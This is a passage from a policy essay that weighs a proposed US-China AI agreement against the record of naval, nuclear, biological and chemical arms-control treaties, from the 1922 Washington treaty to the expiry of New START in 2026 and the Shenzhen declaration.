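Friedman reports that members of the Plan A team individually gave it a 3–15% chance, slightly below the range Kokotajlo gave in July. Friedman's main criticism is that countries can use inspections to check whether a promise is being kept, but not to decide who should be ahead. Sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up would make the deal attractive to China and probably unacceptable to the United States. If the deal instead protected a large American lead, China would see it as containment.

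The usual reply is that both governments would accept an unwelcome balance of power to avoid a catastrophe. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders could understand that danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled themselves. Kokotajlo concedes that China probably believes its position will improve with time, which gives it little reason to make a deal now. He expects China to become more willing if it concludes that it can't catch up. But the United States would then be confident of winning, and he thinks it is probably the less likely of the two to want a deal.

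*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it has no procedure for settling disputes. In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree. The critic asks why either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve such disputes.

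One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. In his view, transparency and destructible data centres would improve on the present situation even if governments had to work out everything else as they went. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign one. Friedman would start with narrow promises, limited inspections, outside arbitration and concessions that each side could reverse.

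### Limits or risk reduction

American analysts also disagree about whether the current talks should aim for limits at all. The mutual limits that Brookings attributes to the former Biden official Chris McGuire are attractive because only an agreement that constrains both countries would give each a reason to stop fearing the other's progress.

McGuire is more doubtful in his own article, CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, than that summary suggests. He calls such agreements "harder" than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and says China is "far less likely" to accept them. He notes that Washington and Moscow reached no nuclear agreements until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, which would be unlikely to make China more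 willing to accept limits.

Brookings wants US and Chinese technical experts to compare ways of testing and securing AI, without making either country's actions depend on the other's. They would begin with shared dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and faulty AI in critical infrastructure. At the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Brookings considers negotiating "red lines" for AI in cyberattacks or military escalation too ambitious for now.

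Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" and thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. For the next year or two, the parallel approach is more realistic. Neither country promises anything, so neither risks keeping a promise that the other breaks. But if each does only what it would have done anyway, both still have nearly as much reason to race. Safer AI and fewer misunderstandings would still be worthwhile.

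The papers in the collection by Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI, but they disagree about the dangers of a race. Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which governments are unsure what their rivals' AI can do, and argues that faster, more open development might be safer. A slowdown without inspections would prolong that uncertainty. Miles Brundage responds that speed itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

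James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival or defend itself perfectly against a nuclear attack. If he is right, a country would gain less by cheating on an AI agreement than many people assume. Karl Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a decisive AI weapon could alone lead to an attack.

### Which risks come with which kind of agreement

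How an agreement could backfire depends on its rung on the ladder. The 2026 understandings are all on the two lowest rungs, where the main danger is false reassurance.

| Rung | How it could feed or displace a race |
|---|---|
| Dialogue and hotline | False reassurance, or a drift into promises that only one side keeps |
| Declared norm | False reassurance, and secret violations that nobody is checking for |
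| Notification and transparency | Work moves below the reporting threshold, and the follower learns from what the leader discloses |
| Verified limit | Countries build up beforehand, shift to uncapped work or hide projects; the follower and outsiders catch up; chips pile up if the limit covers only their use |
| Halt | The same risks as a verified limit, with more to gain from secret projects and from staying outside, because the declared projects stand still |

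## What treaties limiting naval and nuclear forces did to arms races

Rival powers have used treaties to cap their main weapons several times since 1922, and these treaties had some of the side effects that critics predict for an AI agreement. A treaty can lead the parties to build less than they would have without it, shift the race to weapons it doesn't cap, or set limits at levels the parties would have reached anyway. Telling these effects apart requires judging what would have happened without the treaty, which historians still argue about in almost every case.

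### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

When the First World War ended, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the measure of naval power. The United States was committed to 16 under a 1916 programme, and Japan wanted 16 modern ones. In November 1921, at the opening of a conference in Washington, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three navies scrap 66 capital ships, built or under construction, totalling almost 1.9 million tons.

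The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, largely followed his plan. With a few exceptions, it stopped the building of capital ships for ten years. It limited later ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and it set long-term ceilings for the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

| Navy | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Tonnage kept | Long-term ceiling (tons) | Heavy cruisers allowed in 1930 |
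|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 18 |
| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 12 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | Accepted no limit |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | Accepted no limit |

Money was the main reason for signing. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on the navy, Britain was deep in war debt, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships already being built. The powers also settled some Pacific disputes at the same conference. They replaced Britain's alliance with Japan with a looser pact and agreed not to fortify most of their islands there, which made a smaller fleet safer for Japan. American codebreakers helped by reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, which showed that Japan would accept 60% of the American tonnage although it was asking for 70%.

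No inspectors checked whether navies kept to the limits. Governments had to tell each other the dimensions of each new ship and the date construction began, and naval attachés and reporters could see much of the rest in the shipyards. Some navies cheated modestly. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the permitted 10,000 tons.

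#### The move into cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies soon treated the largest permitted cruiser as the standard. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. Congress authorised 15 more heavy cruisers in 1929. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

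The naval treaties prevented more construction than they diverted into other types of ships. The London treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan a combined 435,000 tons or so of heavy cruisers, less than a quarter of the tonnage Hughes had proposed scrapping. Many of the ships on his list were old, but the unfinished American ones alone came to 618,000 tons. The final Washington treaty let the United States complete two of these and turn two more into aircraft carriers. Japan also converted two of its hulls into carriers, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

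#### Japan's withdrawal

Many Japanese naval officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and the London treaty made the quarrel worse. In November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through over the naval staff's objections. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it walked out of another conference in January 1936. The main limits in both treaties expired on December 31, 1936.

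In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, and Britain and the United States also started new battleships. In July 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the US Navy by about 70%. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. This expected decline was one reason Japan attacked when it did.

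#### What would have happened without the treaties

Even without the treaty, some of the 66 ships would probably never have been finished, because the governments couldn't easily afford them. Hughes was giving up vessels that Congress might have cancelled. But a government that cut its programme on its own would have had to trust the others to do the same. None of the three largest navies started a new battleship from 1923 to 1936, and thrift alone probably would not have held all of them back for so long.

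Robert Gordon Kaufman is more critical in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), arguing that naval limitation weakened the democracies, which let their fleets decline while Japan built close to its limits and prepared for war. But the treaties did not require the United States to stay below its ceiling, and Congress did not authorise a fleet of the full permitted size until 1934. Emily Goldman gives more weight to politics in *Sunken Treaties* (1994). She argues that the Washington limits worked while the Pacific settlement behind them lasted, and that the later conferences tried to limit ships without repairing that settlement.

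The naval treaties slowed the battleship race for about 14 years and shifted part of it to cruisers. They did not end the rivalry between Japan and the United States, and the race resumed within months after Japan left them.

### The US-Soviet accords of 1972

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had a few hundred intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By 1972 it had about 1,500, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 since 1967. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles.

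The freeze left the United States with 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618, counting those under construction. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, if they retired older launchers to make room. The United States could accept the smaller numbers because it had more bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and more warheads.

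The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's launchers. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, and a joint commission handled complaints. The system detected at least one serious violation, a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, years after the Americans first complained.

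#### From launchers to warheads

The freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had begun in 1970 to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. It eventually put 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each into existing silos, which gave it 1,100 more warheads without adding launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and its largest missile could carry ten warheads.

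Both governments had proposed a MIRV ban in 1970, each in a version the other was sure to reject. The American version would have banned flight tests, which the Soviet Union still needed, and sent inspectors. The Soviet version would have allowed tests but banned production, which satellites couldn't check. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

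| Date | US strategic warheads | Soviet or Russian strategic warheads | How they were counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About 5,700 | About 2,500 | US government estimates |
| September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 | START I rules |
| December 2001 | 5,949 | 5,518 | START I rules |
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | New START rules |
| Last declaration | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) | New START rules |

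The counting rules differ, so only figures under the same rules are strictly comparable. But the growth between 1972 and 1990 is too large to be due to different rules, and START I's rules undercounted the weapons on bombers.

MIRVs also made crises more dangerous. Good Authority, a political science website, explains that one attacking warhead could destroy a missile carrying several, so a government that feared for its missiles would be tempted to "use or lose" them. The freeze did not create this danger, since the United States had developed MIRVs before the talks, partly to get through Soviet missile defences. It kept deploying them even after the ABM Treaty had largely removed that reason.

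In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John D. Maurer argues that the Nixon administration wanted to steer the competition in this direction. A freeze would stop the Soviet Union from adding launchers, which it did well, and leave the United States free to improve its technology. Defenders of the freeze reply that the Soviet Union had been adding about 200 ICBMs a year and might have continued, and that more launchers would later have meant even more MIRVs. That is a reasonable argument, but Soviet planners had less need for extra silos when one missile could carry up to ten warheads, so the freeze mostly shifted the race from launchers to warheads and technology.

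A cap on the size of AI training runs has a similar weakness, since better algorithms can make models more capable within it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds later. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors might prove a model stayed under a numerical limit without showing that it was safe. Someone has to assess separately whether the quantity being limited is what makes a model dangerous.

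#### Missile defence

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The United States had planned as many as 12 sites. The Soviet Union had 64 interceptors around Moscow and kept them. Without the treaty, each side might have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, which would have prompted more defences.

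Sceptics say that missile defence would have failed even without the treaty, and the American record strongly supports them. The Senate approved the system in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. When the one permitted American site became fully operational in October 1975, the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and has since fielded only 44 long-range interceptors at two sites on its own territory, fewer than the treaty had allowed at one site.

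Even so, a small defence can frighten a rival that expects it to grow. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia is modernising its nuclear forces partly because its leaders believe American defences threaten its ability to retaliate. The treaty probably did restrain the arms race, though by much less than the 12 cancelled sites suggest.

The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated. They signed its successor, SALT II, in June 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it (The Nation, 2026). Both sides broadly complied with SALT II until the United States deliberately exceeded one of its limits in 1986.

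### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles from 1983. The Pershings could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, which left Soviet leaders little time to decide whether a warning was real.

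President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or not. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all of these missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

A complete ban was easier to check than a cap, because even one missile in the wrong place was a violation. The treaty provided for 13 years of inspections, including a constant watch at the gates of one missile factory in each country. Gorbachev accepted the inspections partly because he wanted to cut military spending and partly because the Pershings worried him more than the inspectors did. In February 1987 he also dropped his demand that Reagan first give up his plans for missile defence in space.

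The ban did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and it did not require either side to destroy the warheads. NATO could still strike the same targets with submarine-launched missiles. For this reason, some strategists at the time thought the treaty had more political than military value.

The end of the Cold War is also a weak explanation for the treaty, because the two leaders signed it almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell, when the Soviet Union still had a huge army in central Europe. The treaty may have helped to end the Cold War by showing Western governments that Gorbachev would give up more weapons than they did and let foreigners watch. A Soviet leader less interested in reform might well have kept the SS-20s, since only Gorbachev's arrival had broken the deadlock in the talks.

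#### How the treaty ended

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on intelligence it was reluctant to publish. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. According to Kristensen and colleagues, wreckage from Russian strikes on Ukraine has since confirmed that Russia uses the missile there.

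What the United States and Russia did after the INF Treaty ended in 2019 is some of the best evidence that it had restrained them. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a formerly banned range 16 days after the treaty ended, and sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024. China never joined the treaty and had built a large force of these missiles while it was in effect, which American officials gave as a second reason for leaving.

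The INF Treaty lowered the race between its two parties for about a quarter of a century. It did little to restrain anybody else.

### START I and the end of the Cold War

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, about 40% below what they had in 1990. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991. Five months later the Soviet Union dissolved, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994.

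Inspectors could visit bases, count the warheads on selected missiles and watch weapons being converted or eliminated. The two sides also exchanged data from missile tests. The US Air Force cut up more than 300 B-52 bombers with a guillotine and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for three months so that Soviet and later Russian satellites could confirm the destruction.

By the December 2001 deadline, both countries were under START I's limits, with about 45% fewer warheads than in 1990. The two governments' declarations show far smaller cuts by then than Good Authority's claim that START I removed roughly 80% of all strategic nuclear weapons then in existence. Cuts that large came only later, and START I did not require them.

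The cuts probably came when they did mostly because the Cold War ended. The US stockpile, including short-range weapons and those in storage, fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 11,511 in 1993, before START I took effect. Much of this drop came from promises that George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev made in the autumn of 1991 to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. Each acted alone, expected the other to follow and sent no inspectors. President George W. Bush later halved the stockpile again without a treaty requiring it, from 10,526 warheads in 2001 to 5,113 in 2009.

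START I mainly recorded reductions that both sides wanted by then, but it also made them visible and harder to reverse. A government can put back warheads it has taken off its missiles, but if it has destroyed the silos and bombers, it has to build new ones. The treaty also gave the new governments of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus a legal framework for giving up more than 3,000 strategic warheads that the Soviet collapse had left on their soil.

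Arms control depended heavily on politics. In 1993, the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles and undone the worst displacement of the 1970s. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after disputes over NATO's expansion and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

### New START

In April 2010 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers at 800, including empty ones, so that neither side could keep a large spare stock ready to load. Obama wanted to improve relations with Russia and restore inspections, which had lapsed with START I in December 2009.

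New START required much more of the United States than of Russia. Between 2011 and 2023 the United States reduced its deployed launchers from 882 to 662 and the warheads attributed to them by 381, according to the 2024 edition of Kristensen and colleagues' yearly survey. It did so partly by disabling four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Age and budgets had already brought Russia below the warhead limit when the treaty began, and it ended with 12 more warheads than it had started with.

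The limit may still have restrained Russia, which was replacing its Soviet-era missiles throughout this period and could have loaded more warheads onto the new ones. Its declared total rose to about 1,800 warheads in September 2016 but was back under the cap by the February 2018 deadline, which suggests that the cap mattered. However, the retirement of older missiles could also explain the fall, and by March 2020 the total was only about 1,330, well below what the treaty allowed.

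New START's greatest benefit may have been the information it gave the United States and Russia about each other's nuclear forces. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and they never resumed. By the end, some critics called New START a "zombie" treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

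For most AI agreements, inspectors would have to check what chips were doing as well as count them. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes have precedents and could begin sooner than the technical checks. However, these methods depend on people and would be less reliable if only a few loyal employees knew about a violation.

New START also left out short-range weapons, stored warheads and China. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,800 short-range warheads, and RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, more than double its size five years earlier. New START probably didn't cause China's growth, but that growth made American officials less willing to accept a limit that bound only the United States and Russia.

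### Since New START expired

When New START ended on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia had neither limits on their strategic nuclear weapons nor talks about them for the first time in decades. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, described this as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on those weapons, but the caps had also lapsed from 1977 until START I took effect in 1994. During that period, the two sides observed an expired agreement and an unratified one, and then neither.

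President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for another year. The United States rejected the offer after the expiry and called New START a "bad deal", Kristensen and colleagues report. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, gives the strongest argument for refusing. It says an extension without inspections would have rewarded Russia for breaking earlier agreements and let it cheat at little risk while the United States complied. But Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told senators that another year of the limits would have given the United States time to respond to China without facing a rapid Russian build-up, according to The War Zone.

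*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to the treaty. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, citing a source, that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

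#### How fast each side could build up

Both countries have spare warheads in storage and room for them on existing missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but fully loading its submarines would take months and its ICBMs several years. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that both countries could field hundreds more weapons in weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

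So far neither appears to have done so. Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, and Putin is due to reconsider in 2027. In May 2026 Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, had its first known successful flight test in four years, which suggests that Russia is limited as much by its ability to build missiles as by its promises.

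The United States has sent mixed signals about expanding its nuclear arsenal since New START expired. Within days, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that Washington was considering a larger force. In March the Air Force tested a Minuteman III with two warhead carriers, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, but it had also flown such tests while the treaty was in force. In August officials described a review that would put more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons and less on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) noted that putting less emphasis on destroying those forces could remove a main reason for a bigger strategic arsenal. If so, the competition would shift towards short-range weapons, which New START never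 covered.

This fits the prediction in CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* that the treaty's end would not itself start an arms race. Ten months is too short to show whether the prediction is right, and outsiders now have less information. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia remains below the old limits, yet their estimate for its missiles alone is 1,596 warheads, slightly above the limit of 1,550. An error of 3% would explain the difference, and an inspection could once have helped to resolve it. RAND argues that losing such information makes the world less safe even without a new race.

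#### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the same day as the talks about military AI. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement. Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the statement gave no date for the dialogue and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

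Trump told Fox News that morning that China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons before China stopped building its own. China has long said that the two larger powers must make deep cuts before it joins any talks on limits. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, which may mean China is slightly more open to talks or may just be an omission. The declaration combines a promised dialogue with a norm, so it ranks well below any of the treaties it might replace on the ladder of agreements.

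### The treaties by outcome

The Washington treaty appears twice below because it had different effects on battleships and cruisers.

| Outcome | Treaty | What the parties limited | Where the competition went | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the race | Washington, 1922, for battleships | New battleships, for about 14 years | Cruisers and other smaller ships | Japan left; the limits expired in 1936 |
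| Lowered the race | INF, 1987 | 2,692 missiles destroyed | Missiles at sea and in the air; China | Russia cheated; the US left in 2019 |
| Probably lowered it, modestly | ABM, 1972 | Missile defence sites | Research on defences | The US left in 2002 |
| Displaced the race | SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads, through MIRVs | Expired in 1977 |
| Displaced the race | Washington, 1922, for cruisers | The size of a cruiser, not the number | Cruisers of the largest permitted size | London treaty capped them in 1930 |
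| Mostly recorded it | START I, 1991 | Warheads, missiles and bombers, cut by nearly half | Little, as the Cold War was over | Expired in 2009 |
| Lowered it slightly for the US, mostly recorded it for Russia | New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads and launchers | Short-range weapons; China | Expired in February 2026 |

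## What weapons bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

The naval and missile treaties mostly limited weapons that both sides kept. Governments have also agreed to give up some weapons altogether and to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Proposals for AI borrow from both ideas. A halt to superintelligence would be a ban, and a US-China deal to keep the most advanced chips away from everyone else would be a kind of non-proliferation treaty.

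### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then cut a ban on research and a system of on-site checks from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

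At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for wartime production, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

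Ken Alibek was second in command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the programme. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had overseen about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, more than half of the programme's total. His figures imply a programme of up to 64,000 people, with more sites than Leitenberg counts. Soviet military scientists studied about 50 disease agents and turned about a dozen into weapons, according to defectors' reports in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. From 1984, their top priority was to make germs such as plague resistant to Western antibiotics.

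The United States did not restart its programme, so there was never a two-sided race. A forecasting question like the one proposed for 2030, which requires both governments to build up, would have resolved no throughout. Counting only races would make the convention look like a success, although one of its main members violated it from the day it took effect.

#### What the Soviet side believed

Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet officials distrusted Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, usually saying the work had moved to universities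 and private companies, and that they had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false, because they saw the raw reports.

The FBI and the US Army had made the story easier to believe by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. They kept this up until mid-1971, well after Nixon's announcement. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg testified two years later that, judging from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the false reports changed how much anthrax the Soviet Union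 made but not whether it cheated. The Soviet documents that might settle the matter are still secret.

The Soviet weapons programme was motivated by scientists' desire for research funding as well as by fear of the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which his country lagged. Zilinskas repeats a remark attributed to him, that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." If the desire for funding was the main cause, inspections of American laboratories would have removed an excuse for the programme but not the reason for it. AI laboratories that want state money can point to a foreign rival in the same way.

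#### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no firm evidence until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Leitenberg says Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, the year Alibek defected. Russia then promised to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and the three main sites were still closed in 2014. Zilinskas notes in an earlier article that the public did not hear Pasechnik's story until 1994.

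Good evidence of a violation that involved tens of thousands of people therefore emerged more than 14 years after the convention entered into force. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the follower needs 12 months to overtake the leader, so the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues suggest could be far too slow in a closed state.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, provides for the inspections that the biological treaty lacked. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September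 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, more than a decade after the final deadline.

Much of this might have happened without the convention. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Armies had also found that gas was awkward to use and that soldiers could protect themselves against it. The convention added a way to verify the destruction, and it made a return to large-scale production much harder to hide.

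The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a stronger tool, which no member has ever used. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing would clear a guilty state, or that the accused would demand one in return. A right to inspect any suspicious data centre would look just as impressive in an AI agreement, but governments might never use it either.

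Some members have broken the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up its declared stockpile. International investigators later found that its forces kept using sarin and chlorine. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared weapons, Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, nearly killed a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The treaty bans any poison meant as a weapon, but Novichok agents were not on its lists of chemicals for routine inspection until 2020.

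*Our WMD treaties are working* argues that the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons have been effective in curbing their spread and use, though some more than others. That judgment is fair for chemical weapons if the aim was to eliminate arsenals big enough for a war. Inspectors have done much less about the small amounts that an assassin needs. A limit on AI might face the same difficulty if dangerous systems became cheap to train.

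### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came when only the United States had them. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

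Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

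The two sides disagreed about who would take the risk while the system was being built. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and stop its research while the United States still had bombs, and even afterwards only Americans would have known how to make one. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its weapons without being able to know whether Soviet scientists had stopped their work. Foreign inspectors would also have seen much of the very secretive Soviet Union, an early case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

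The race had already begun. Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. It is hard to think of terms that both Stalin and the US Senate would have accepted, so the plan's failure probably did not cause the race. The failure is better evidence that a leader and a follower will struggle to agree on a control system whose first stage keeps the follower behind. Plan A would address this problem by letting China catch up.

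### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* explains that these states promised to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. In return, the other members promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Argentina called this bargain "the disarmament of the disarmed". Non-nuclear members must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

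In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could see a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four then and there are nine now, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Kennedy was warning more than forecasting, so the gap between his numbers and the outcome is a poor measure of the treaty's effect.

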